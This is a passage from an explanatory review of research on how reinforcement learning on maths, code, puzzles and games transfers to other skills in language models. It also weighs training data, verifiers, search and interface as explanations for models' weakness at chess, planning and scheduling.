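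The base score of 10.7% on ACPBench was probably also due to format. The test asks multiple-choice questions about planning problems, each with four options, so random guessing would score 25%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same base model scored 54.3% with its standard chat template. With that base score, the index for reinforcement learning would be about 14.

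The corrected figures support the paper's main conclusion better than the printed ones. When ACPBench is left out, the model trained with reinforcement learning still gained on science, code and medicine, while the supervised models gained nothing on average. But the transfer was much smaller than an index near 80 implies.

### Why imitation transfers less well

In supervised fine-tuning, a model often has to imitate text that it would not have written. Huan and colleagues had each trained model answer questions, then checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token of its answers. On one short algebra puzzle, 15 tokens had shifted in rank after reinforcement learning and 390 after supervised fine-tuning. The model trained with supervised fine-tuning also used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" needlessly when responding to a simple request to write an email.

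The version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, identifies on-policy training as the key to transfer. On-policy training means a model learns from its own output. Reinforcement learning does this by design, but supervised learning can do it too. The abstract reports that models trained this way transfer their gains whichever signal they learn from. The two methods can affect other skills differently even when they use the same checker and maths problems. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on maths disturbed other skills less than imitation did, though the gains outside maths were limited.

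Cheng, Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with almost the same maths problems, on Qwen3-14B and on Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model. The changes after reinforcement learning, in percentage points, often went in opposite directions:

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +18.8 | +2.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| CodeContests (programming) | +2.6 | −3.4 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +11.8 | −4.3 |
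| ToolUse (calling other software) | −8.2 | +9.3 |

Gemma had already been instruction-tuned, whereas Qwen3-14B was a base model, which may explain part of the difference. Gemma also gained little in maths, so it had less to transfer. When the researchers added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's maths training, its planning score rose from 54.3% to 72.1%. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that training on maths and code can help with planning, although answering multiple-choice questions about plans is easier than writing a plan with hundreds of steps.

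### Transfer between generated puzzles

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduces a library of more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. The problems include algebra, algorithms, logic, geometry and games, and each program can produce as many as a trainer needs at an adjustable difficulty.

The researchers first measured transfer within a category by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on some of its tasks and testing the model on a held-out one. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra, from 52.3% to 59.7% in algorithms, from 89.7% to 96.0% in arithmetic and from 0% to 3.3% in games. The games result amounts to about five correct answers in 150 (50 test problems in each of three runs), though the researchers describe it as a new ability.

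They then trained on one category and tested on others:

| Tested category | Score before | Trained on | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | Algorithms | 52.9% |
| Algebra | 23.8% | Games | 45.6% |
| Geometry | 0.8% | Algorithms | 23.2% |
| Cognition | 11.6% | Logic | 24.9% |
| Cognition | 11.6% | Games | 24.7% |
| Games | 8.4% | Algebra | 9.2% |
| Games | 8.4% | Logic | 7.6% |

Training on games improved the model's algebra, but training on algebra did almost nothing for its performance on games. When the model trained on games, its reward levelled off early, while most other categories kept improving. Stojanovski and colleagues suspect that the model had trouble with spatial reasoning when boards were presented as text. As in GURU, maths-like skills improved after many kinds of training. The results also make training on games worth studying separately.

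Better formatting may also account for some of these gains. The training reward included a bonus for correct formatting, which the model learned within the first few steps. The tests counted only correct answers, but a model that formats its answers properly would have fewer marked wrong because of their format.

### New skills or better use of old ones

If a model could already solve a problem occasionally, training may only make it succeed more often. Researchers check for this by letting the base model try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

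1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 15% in 16 attempts and almost 100% in 1,024. A problem that the base model fails 1,024 times is therefore probably one it can't solve, or can almost never solve.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3-14B before and after training on maths. On the AIME 2024 problems, the score for a single attempt rose from 16% to 33%, but the number solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 27 of the 30 problems to 25. On the AIME 2025 problems, the single-attempt score rose from 12% to 24%, and the number solved at least once rose from 23 to 25. On BoxNet, one of the Reasoning Gym tasks, the single-attempt score rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%. Training on maths and code together raised that share to 67%. Maths training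 made Qwen more reliable on contest maths but had no consistent effect on the range of contest problems it could solve. It clearly widened the range on BoxNet, an unfamiliar task. The AIME counts are weak evidence about range because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer to a given problem within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

The GURU models also compared differently with their base models on contest maths and logic puzzles. On contest maths, the 7-billion-parameter model fell behind its base model once each had 64 attempts. On zebra puzzles, models of both sizes solved puzzles that the base models did not, and the 32-billion-parameter model was still solving more with 256 attempts.

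To explain how the same training can help one task and harm another, Cheng, Huang and colleagues split an answer into two stages, choosing a strategy and carrying it out. In their simplified mathematical model, reinforcement learning keeps the strategies that the training problems favour most, drops the others, and leaves the relative odds of the survivors unchanged. The chance of picking a strategy that works on a new task then becomes

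(base probability of strategies that are both favoured and valid) ÷ (base probability of all favoured strategies)

Suppose the base model faces a planning problem and works through the moves 20% of the time, sets up equations 50% of the time and makes an educated guess 30% of the time. Maths training then eliminates guessing and keeps the other two in the same ratio. If only working through the moves solves the problem, the model's chance of success rises from 20% to 20/70, or about 29%, although it has learned nothing new about planning. On a task where only guessing works, its chance falls from 30% to zero.

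Real models don't drop strategies so completely, and the proof assumes that the training problems have nothing in common. But the general idea fits the researchers' comparison of 240 questions, in which the trained model used an average of 2.7 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.2. About 13% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear among the base model's 16 answers to the same question. The trained model may have learned new strategies, or the base model may have used them too rarely for them to show up in 16 attempts.

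### From small models to the frontier

These experiments show that skill in maths doesn't automatically bring skill in logic puzzles, and that a developer could improve a model greatly in such a domain with a few thousand extra practice problems. Developers do mix domains in this way. For example, MBZUAI used GURU in developing its reasoning model, K2 Think.

The size of the transfer in a frontier model is much harder to infer, partly because its undisclosed training data may already include problems from the tested domain. The models in these studies had 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the main runs on Qwen3-14B lasted 140 to 200 training steps. Scale may change the results, but these studies offer only partial evidence of how. The pattern of gains in GURU was much the same at 7 and 32 billion parameters, but the larger model kept finding more solutions to zebra puzzles when it had more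 attempts.

Longer training is another uncertainty. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted two curves to the scores from the first 200 steps. The simpler one is

score = starting score + B × log(compute ÷ reference compute)

where B is a constant, so that every doubling of computing power adds the same number of points. They then continued the training to step 350. The curves predicted the later maths scores well, but they were less reliable for code and planning. A short run therefore gives a poor forecast of transfer even for the same model on the same data.

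Frontier models also train on far more varied problems, which might produce a more general skill. GURU provides a limited test of this, with models trained on the full mixture of six domains and two tests from outside them. On LiveBench, a varied set of questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.6%, against 12.6% to 19.8% for three earlier models trained mostly on maths and science. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 34.3%, against 28.8% for the better of two earlier models. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions precisely, training on the mixture gave no clear advantage at either size. The larger model's lead on LiveBench may mean that variety helps bigger models more, but the earlier models differed in other ways too.

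## Training on games instead of maths and code

The Reasoning Gym experiments suggested that training a small model on games could improve its algebra, while training it on algebra did little to improve its performance on games. Several other studies have since trained models on games alone. The models usually improved a lot at the games they practised, somewhat at unfamiliar games, and by a few points on many tests without games. In the closest comparison so far, training on games helped about as much as training on maths problems.

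### The same recipe on games, maths and code

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) presents 362 tasks, including mazes, dungeon exploration, arcade games and puzzles. The model receives each game as a grid of characters, with a legend and status information such as health, and chooses an action by name. The researchers used the same reinforcement learning recipe to train three copies of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. One trained on 100 of the games, one on 100 hard maths problems and one on 100 programming problems.

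On new instances of the 100 training games, the model's mean return rose from 0.012 to 0.319 within 100 updates, on a scale from −1 to 1, so even a small model can learn many games at once. The researchers didn't test the model on games outside the 100.

They then gave all the models 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, with three attempts at each and up to 32,768 tokens per attempt:

| Training problems | Correct | Gain over the untrained model, points |
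|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | – |
| Games | 63.5% | 7.4 |
| Maths | 62.3% | 6.3 |
| Code | 59.0% | 2.9 |

The model trained on games scored 1.19 points higher than the model trained on maths, with a 95% interval of 0.38 to 2.02. This interval covers only the random choice of test problems. The researchers trained each model once, and a second run with different random choices could easily shift a score by a point. The lead also depends on the test settings. The maths-trained model was ahead when answers were limited to 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, and there was no clear difference at 16,000. The maths-trained model also solved slightly more problems at least once in three attempts, 74.7% against 74.2%.

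The game-trained model may have improved on the untrained model partly because it finished more answers within the token limit. It hit the limit in 7% of its attempts, compared with 23% for the untrained model. Training on maths and code also made answers shorter, so this doesn't explain why training on games worked better.

The games had more variety, because they produced new instances each time, while the maths and code problems were fixed. Over 100 updates of 32 problems each, a model would see every maths or code problem about 32 times. The model may also have had less left to learn from maths, because it already solved 85% to 90% of recent AIME problems before this training. The experiment therefore shows what is worth adding to a model that is already good at maths, but not that games would teach more than maths from scratch.

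The game-trained model did not clearly improve at contest maths or at repairing real software:

| Test | Untrained | After games | Change, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathArena (contest maths) | 78.6% | 78.4% | −0.1 | −2.5 to 2.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 9.6% | 7.2% | −2.4 | −4.8 to 0.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repair) | 8.0% | 8.9% | +0.9 | −1.6 to 3.3 |

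The researchers didn't report these tests for the models trained on maths and code, so it is unclear whether training on 100 maths problems would have worked any better.

### Learning games with hidden rules

A stricter test is whether training on some games helps with others whose rules the model has never seen. *WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with games based on the video game The Witness, in which the player draws a path through a grid from a start to a goal. Hidden rules determine which paths count, such as requiring the path to pass through certain marked points. When the model submits a wrong path, the game highlights the cells that break a rule. There are 22 games for training, 8 public ones for validation and 17 private ones for the final test. No test game shares a rule with the training games.

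The private games are hard for frontier models too. Scoring follows ARC-AGI-3 and covers the first five of each game's 20 levels. In tests between July and September 2026, without code or other tools, Claude Fable 5 scored 36.4 and GPT-6 Astra 27.6. Each solved under a quarter of all levels, but a run ends at the first unsolved level, so the models never attempted many of the later ones.

The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, for 30 rounds. In each round it played every training game eight times and earned a point for each level it solved, with a bonus for finishing a game and a small penalty for each call to the model. With its long hidden reasoning switched off, the model's score on the private games rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and the number of levels it solved rose from 67 to 122 of 1,700. The untrained model scored 6.4 with that reasoning on.

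To find out what the training had taught, the researchers ran the eight validation games again and stated the rules in the prompt:

| Model | Rules hidden | Rules given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after 10 rounds of training | 15.9 | 47.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 97.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 98.6 |

General advice of the same length but without the rules added only 1 to 5 points. The frontier models could play almost perfectly once they knew the rules, so their main difficulty was discovering them. The untrained Qwen model couldn't use the rules even when it had them. After training on games with hidden rules, it could, and the training seems to have improved its ability to follow rules more than its ability to discover them.

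Some of the improvement carried over to tasks without grids. On four tests of forming and checking hypotheses, the trained model gained 4.1 points on average (interval 2.1 to 6.2). It gained 4.8 points at decoding invented ciphers and 3.4 at working out physical laws from simulated experiments. Ning and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on maths, so other training might have produced the same gains.

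### From arcade games to geometry

Other studies trained models that can read images. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on two simple games, a method they call ViGaL. In Snake, the model sees the board and names the best and the worst next move. In Rotation, it sees two pictures of an object and decides whether someone has turned it by 90 or 180 degrees. These are its average scores on other kinds of question, next to those of MM-Eureka, a model that other researchers had built from the same base by training on maths:

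| Training | Maths with images | Geometry | Counting and arithmetic with pictured objects | College subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 44.8% | 54.9% | 45.7% |
| Snake | 49.4% | 55.0% | 82.6% | 46.2% |
| Rotation | 49.3% | 57.9% | 80.7% | 45.9% |
| Both games | 50.6% | 57.1% | 81.7% | 47.7% |
| Maths (MM-Eureka) | 50.1% | 28.4% | 79.3% | 46.4% |

The paper reports that training on games beat training on maths by 28.7 points in geometry, but that figure is misleading because the geometry score averages two tests. On one, MM-Eureka, the maths-trained model, scored 53.1%, slightly more than the game-trained model's 51.0%. On the other, MM-Eureka scored 3.8%, while the untrained model scored 45.6%. That drop probably comes from the form of its answers rather than from lost knowledge of geometry.

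The largest gain, in counting and arithmetic with pictured objects, was nearly the same after games and after maths. As with the maths scores in GURU, very different kinds of training may have brought out an ability that the base model already had. But the gain almost disappeared when Xie and colleagues trained the model on Snake with randomly chosen moves marked as correct, so practice in giving answers was not enough.

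Training on Snake improved the model's scores even when the board was described only in text. Its average across maths, geometry and pictured objects rose from 49.1% to 59.6%, compared with 62.3% when it also saw images. Supervised fine-tuning on the same Snake data lowered the maths score from 47.7% to 38.0%.

The skills that transferred depended on the game. Snake, which is played on a grid, helped most with questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, and Rotation helped more with angles and lengths. Training on both raised the model's total score on seven unfamiliar Atari games from 1,253 to 2,251, but most of that increase came from Ms. Pacman, and the model's Breakout score fell from 9 to 0.

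*Game-RL* (Tong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used many more games. Its method, Code2Logic, generates questions from a game's program code. For Sokoban, a language model writes the game, then helps to design a question such as where the player will be after moving left, up, down and down. Another program sets up random boards, runs the moves through the game's code and records the correct answer. The method produced about 140,000 questions on 30 games, 20 for training and 10 for testing.

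Training on 5,000 of these game questions raised three vision models' average scores on seven general tests by 1.9 to 2.65 points. One of the models gained 2.4 points from 5,000 game questions, compared with 1.6 to 2.9 points from 8,000 maths questions, depending on which of three maths sets was used. Training on both the game questions and the best maths set raised its average by 3.3 points.

After training on a few thousand questions, the model that gained 2.65 points improved its accuracy from 25.8% to 32.1% on the training games and from 27.1% to 30.5% on the ten others. People scored 81.6% on those ten, so most of the weakness remained.

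### How a game is represented

A model can play the same game much better or worse depending on how the software shows it. Suppose a player stands with a tree directly above, water to the right and a stone below and to the left. A text description might list "0, −1: tree", "1, 0: water" and "−1, 1: stone", where the numbers give each object's position relative to the player. As characters, with @ for the player, the same scene is:

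```
. T .
. @ ~
S . .
```

Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared three such formats in Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and descends through nine floors. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward with the character grid, 3.7% with images and 0.3% with the game's original text, which lists 99 cells one after another. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models also did best with the grid.

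The character grid probably helps because it shows directly which things are next to each other, whereas the model has to rebuild the map from coordinates when given the text list. But the grid also includes the player's absolute position, which the list lacks, and each score averages only five games. The advantage was less consistent in four other games, where the grid raised 12 of 20 average scores across five models, left five unchanged and lowered three.

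The board's format matters less for some strong models. When the Witness games were shown as the raw 64 by 64 grid of cells that the game engine draws, instead of a labelled character board, Claude Opus 5 still scored about 30, but Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 22.8 to 11.0 and Qwen3.8-27B from 6.4 to 1.0. A weak score on an unfamiliar game can therefore come from trouble reading the board, much as a chess model may miscount the squares in a line of FEN.

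How a task is presented also affects whether a model can learn it. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained vision models on games and puzzles shown as images. Adding captions that describe the image improved learning in every environment they tested, and removing the rules from the prompt sometimes prevented learning. Both changes had a larger effect than the choice among three reinforcement learning algorithms.

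### Variety, shared skills and model size

Training on a single game can reward tricks that work nowhere else. *Stratagem* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on a card game that learns a king beats a queen, when the useful lesson would be to list the cases and work out the expected value of each. To counter this, its method gives more weight to attempts whose reasoning looks transferable and develops as the game goes on. The paper reports gains in maths, code and general reasoning.

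Another remedy is to train on more games. Tong and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 questions drawn from either 4 or 20 games, and training on 20 games helped more on general tests. Meng and colleagues found that training on categories with diverse skills transferred widely, while narrow training sometimes lowered scores elsewhere.

Varying the rules of training games may matter more than varying the boards. Ning and colleagues trained a model on a fixed set of levels for each game, then tested it on unseen boards in four of the games. The model had improved on those boards too, and they concluded that trainers should concentrate on varying the rules. The test shows that the model hadn't just memorised its boards, but it doesn't show that more boards wouldn't have helped, because the researchers didn't train a model with them.

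Puzzles without opponents or moves can also teach skills that maths uses. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that got better at hard maths problems after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on constraint puzzles alone. Rewarding unusual reasoning during training added a further 7 percentage points to the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

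Model size seems to matter, but the evidence is confounded. Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, did not improve at all under the same training on the Witness games. It is also from an older generation than Qwen3.8-27B, so size may not be the only reason. The 4-billion-parameter model that learned 100 games in GlyphBench was from the same generation as Qwen3.5-9B, but those games came with instructions. Qwen3.5-9B solved only 44 of 1,700 levels in the private Witness games, even with long reasoning switched on. It may have had too few successes in training to learn from, and easier first levels might have helped.

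## Data, checkers, search and interface: testing the explanations

A 4-billion-parameter model learned a hundred games within a hundred training updates, so weakness at games isn't built into language models. There are four possible explanations for why the large commercial models were weak at them anyway: gaps in the training data, a lack of checkers to verify answers, poor search, and a poor connection between model and task. No single explanation covers every case. A combination fits best, in which companies didn't reward success in these domains until recently and the software around the models made several weaknesses look worse than they were. Poor search explains fewer cases than the early studies suggested.

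### Training data

In July 2026, Epoch AI blamed models' poor results at Earthborne Rangers on the kinds of material that companies had trained them on. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, went further in a 2026 talk. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him as saying that users "fly" on tasks that were part of a model's reinforcement learning and struggle on tasks outside the training data. The main example is chess, at which GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5. In Dubach's summary, a model's ability depends on what laboratories choose to train it on.

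Laboratories supply both the text for pretraining and the tasks for reinforcement learning, though, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* tested how the two interact in chess. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from Lichess, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then applied reinforcement learning to puzzles. The better a model predicted human moves after pretraining, the more puzzles it solved after a given amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. Pretraining therefore strongly affects how much a model gains from practice, at least when the text and the practice belong to the same domain.

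Comparing OpenAI's models is a rough way to separate the two at a larger scale. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains came from the training that followed. o1's chess rating is 148 and GPT-5.1's is 1,430. If SemiAnalysis is right, the original pretraining text can't explain the difference. GPT-5.1 also loses most of its strength when it has to move without a chain of thought, which suggests that the later reasoning training produced much of that strength.

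If the data explanation refers to text, it predicts that models should be good at chess, because they have seen so many games, and bad at timetabling, because people rarely write down how they made a timetable. Models are bad at timetabling, but for years they were bad at chess too. If the explanation refers to reinforcement learning tasks, it fits almost every case, but partly because companies keep their tasks secret, so anyone can attribute a sudden improvement to training that outsiders can't see.

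New domains can test the claim that models can do only what they have practised. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote good planning heuristics for three domains that had never been public, and the newest models improve at Earthborne Rangers between their first and last playthroughs. Both results conflict with that claim but fit a looser version, in which practice on code or other long tasks teaches habits that carry over.

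### How laboratories obtain practice problems

In reinforcement learning, an environment is a set of tasks, a way to act on them, and a program that scores the result. In a review of 2025 quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy describes training on checkable rewards as a major new stage that had become standard that year, with maths and code puzzles as the typical environments.

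Laboratories build some environments themselves and buy others from specialist companies. They rarely say what the environments contain, so outsiders can't count how many involve board games or timetables. Published research such as Reasoning Gym and Code2Logic shows that puzzles and games are easy to produce. Environments for office work are harder to build, because someone has to collect realistic files, recreate the software and decide what counts as a good result.

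Companies have a commercial reason to pay for the harder kind. SemiAnalysis reports that evaluations are moving from abstract intelligence towards usefulness at work, and cites GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, as the best example. If companies train models for what they evaluate, they will spend on spreadsheets and software repair long before chess. This would explain how chess could be neglected despite having excellent checkers. Google, whose models lead the chess rankings, may be an exception, but it hasn't said whether it trains them on chess.

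### Checkers

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, started from the observation that many tasks are much easier to check than to solve. A Sudoku takes a long time to fill in and a moment to verify. Reinforcement learning needs only the verification, so Wei proposed a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Tasks suit this kind of training if they have five properties:

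1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the checker at once.
4. The checker's verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. Solutions to the same problem can be ranked from better to worse.

Wei adds that preparation can make a task easier to check, as an answer key does for contest mathematics and a good set of tests does for code. As evidence for the law, Wei notes that most popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties and that AI has solved most of them. Wei also says that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, which weakens this evidence because it leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison.

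Andrej Karpathy similarly argued in *Verifiability* (November 2025) that ordinary programs automate tasks people can specify, while neural networks automate tasks people can verify, because a network can practise them. To practise, a model must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each. Karpathy expected fast progress in maths, code and "anything that looks like puzzles with correct answers", and slower progress in creative and strategic work. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* also reports that reinforcement learning on language models worked best where rewards are checkable.

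Games and planning don't fit this explanation easily. Chess meets all of Karpathy's conditions, and an engine that grades every move gives it all five of Wei's properties. A validator can automatically check plans in any PDDL domain. But in April 2026, five months after Karpathy's essay, GPT-5.5 still played chess little better than a program choosing moves at random. This doesn't contradict the verifier's law, which concerns how easy training would be, and the Princeton researchers who built Queen found that training on engine feedback worked very well. But the law isn't enough to predict which skills a particular model has today, because those depend on three further conditions.

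A model has to be trained on the domain itself. The clearest evidence comes from small models, whose logic scores rose far more after training on logic puzzles than after training on the same number of maths problems. Models are now also trained on optimisation problems close to scheduling. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on industrial problems, with a reward based on whether the answer has a valid format, whether its program runs, and whether the program finds the correct value. Correct attempts earn a bonus for using a strategy that few other attempts used. An attempt gets no bonus if its code doesn't match its declared strategy, for example if it declares a heuristic search but calls an exact solver.

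Early attempts must also succeed sometimes, because the model learns nothing from a batch of identical failures. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) links the gains from reinforcement learning to the number of problems on which a model both succeeds and fails, but the evidence comes from only one model and 64 maths problems. This condition is easy to meet in planning, where a trainer can start with three blocks and add more. It may be harder to meet in an unfamiliar game. The 9-billion-parameter model that solved almost none of the Witness levels also learned nothing from training on them.

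Finally, the reward should show which step was wrong. If 40 moves contribute equally and independently to the result of a chess game, each accounts for 2.5% of the variation in results. A trainer who rewards only the result is then mostly rewarding each move for what happened on the other 39. Grading each move with an engine removes this noise. For its chess puzzles, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* used a grader that checked each move and ended an attempt at the first wrong one, but the model earned a reward only if it got the whole line right. If a model finds each move 60% of the time, it completes a one-move puzzle in 60% of attempts and a five-move puzzle in 8%. Eight attempts at the five-move puzzle would all fail about half the time. After training, the models still had trouble with continuations of more than five moves.

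This last condition helps but is not essential, since DeepSeek-R1 learned contest maths from final answers alone. A detailed reward matters most when complete successes are rare, as they were on the harder logic grids.

A checker used in training is also different from one that helps during use. Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* separates problems that can be checked as they stand, such as a coding task with its own tests, from those that need privileged information, such as a contest problem with an answer key. A plan can be checked as it stands, because the problem states everything needed to test it. Checking that a chess move is the best one needs privileged information unless the model has an engine. Checking a claim that no plan exists also needs privileged information, which may explain why models still recognise so few unsolvable planning problems.

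### Search, and whether reinforcement learning adds ability

The case that search is the main limit rests on puzzle experiments by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, and on the finding that bigger models got better at single planning steps but hardly better at reasoning about everything that could happen. To search in text, a model has to compare several sequences of moves and return to earlier positions without mixing them up. If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already has, no number of checkable problems will teach it to do this.

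Yue and colleagues (2025) argued for this limit in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving each model many attempts at a problem. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base models caught up or overtook them. The range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on. The base models could also already produce the trained models' reasoning, so Yue and colleagues treated the base model as an upper bound. Six popular reinforcement learning methods performed similarly, and none got close to that bound. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning.

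Other researchers soon disagreed. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* summarises two replies from 2025: Yuan and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning combines existing skills into new ones, and Sun and colleagues found sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering the training problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. But several later studies support the original observation. *MS-TTRL* (2026) cites two from 2026 in which single-attempt scores rose while scores over many attempts fell. It also lists methods that try to prevent this drop by rewarding success across a group of attempts or by discouraging a model from settling on a few familiar approaches.

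Chess allows a closer look, because researchers can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. Pure sharpening would raise each of those probabilities to some power and rescale them. If a model gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 38% and 2%, squaring and rescaling changes these to 71%, 29% and 0.08%. If the 2% move is the right one, sharpening makes the model less likely to choose it.

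In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, sharpening described the average change, but the fit was only moderate and the amount of sharpening varied greatly between positions. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three, which sharpening alone would rarely do, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred. These effects partly cancelled out, so the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed nearly flat for the larger models, while single-attempt scores rose. Their written search covered more candidate moves but went no deeper.

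The answer therefore seems to depend on how well pretraining covered the domain. Qwen models became more reliable at contest maths without solving a clearly wider range of problems, but they solved zebra puzzles that their base models never solved. A solution counts as "already within the base model" even if it turns up only once in a thousand attempts. Someone then has to recognise the right attempt, and a chess player can't submit a thousand moves and keep the best.

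On long tasks, sharpening can also look like a new ability, because a small gain in accuracy per move greatly raises the chance of finishing without an error. Much of what the puzzle studies measured as a limit on search was a limit on how reliably models make each move.

Poor search remains the best explanation for failures where choices interact, as in Sokoban, River Crossing and planning problems with several extra constraints. It doesn't explain failures on the corridor puzzles, which need only counting, or on the lift problems in Miconic, which have a simple recipe. The strongest evidence against it as a general explanation is Queen, which reached a rating near 2,700 without trying out moves during play, although its training analyses did look a move ahead.

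### Interface

OpenAI and NVIDIA have both argued for the interface explanation. The case for it is strongest on ARC-AGI-3, where better software alone recovered most of the points GPT-5.6 Sol had been missing.

The connection has three parts, which matter in different places. The first, representation, is how the software shows the state. It made a large difference even to GPT-5.6 Sol in Craftax, although strong models usually cope better with awkward formats than small ones.

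Memory matters most when a task takes many turns. When models played Earthborne Rangers, condensing the history earlier helped GPT-5.5 but harmed Claude Fable 5, so no one setting suits every model.

A tool helps when it takes over the step that the model gets wrong. A solver improved the quality of GPT-5.5's schedules but couldn't correct the constraints that the model had misstated.

The interface can't explain differences between models tested in the same harness. On the Lichess scale, every model gets the same board and retry rule, yet the ratings range from 148 to 2,243. Neither programming tools nor an ordinary strategy guide brought the July models close to the Earthborne Rangers expert.

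### The cases side by side

| Case | Training data | Checkers | Search | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Fits if companies' chess training varied, which is unconfirmed | Engines always existed, so only their use can matter | Explains errors late in a line, but Queen plays without search | Small effect for strong models |
| Classical planning | Helps, but GPT-5.6 Sol also handled unpublished domains | Exact, cheap, and followed by fast progress | Fits Sokoban, not Miconic | A planner helped GPT-5.4 but not Gemini 3 Flash |
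| Scheduling | Fits, since textbook job-shop code is common and roster code rarer | Exact if the trainer has the original data | Mostly solved by solvers | Large effect, but misread constraints remain |
| Long puzzles | Fits River Crossing and the failures on easy 15-puzzle boards | Exact | Fits River Crossing, while Hanoi needs only care | Large effect from one call per move and voting |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Possible, since similar games are easy to generate | Automatic scores | Eased by simulators that models write | Largest effect of any case |
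| Earthborne Rangers | Fits the July results better than the later learning | Automatic count of objectives | Early play was short-sighted | Mixed effects from summaries |
| Small models trained on one domain | Strong fit | Strong fit once trainers use them | Little direct evidence | Answer format accounts for some gains |
| Small models trained on games | Strong fit for the games they practised | Strong fit once trainers use them | Little direct evidence | Board layout changes scores greatly |

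The two columns that fit best change together, because a company that adds a domain to reinforcement learning adds practice data and starts using a checker at the same time. Public results for commercial models therefore can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the checker.

### What varied training should favour

If companies add many domains at once, a model might start to improve in domains that nobody added. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* in December 2026. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the pressures that make a trait, meaning any recognisable habit of a model, more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across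 environments.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, from evolutionary biology, for a similar purpose. The equation splits the change in a trait's average into selection and transmission. Selection is proportional to the covariance between the trait and the reward:

covariance = average of (trait × reward) − (average trait) × (average reward)

Suppose four of eight attempts begin by listing the cases. Three of those four succeed, and one of the other four does. The covariance between listing cases and success is 3/8 − (1/2 × 1/2) = 0.125, so the update makes listing cases more common. If the four attempts that list cases also contain the word "wait", that word has the same covariance with success and becomes more common too, although it did nothing to help. Transmission covers changes in the trait that come from the model itself changing, rather than from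 successful attempts becoming more common.

The researchers tested the equation on patterns of activity inside a model while it trained on school maths problems. They removed transmission by training only the layers after the one they measured. The equation accurately accounted for the changes in those patterns over 20 updates, even though the reward depended only on whether the answers were right.

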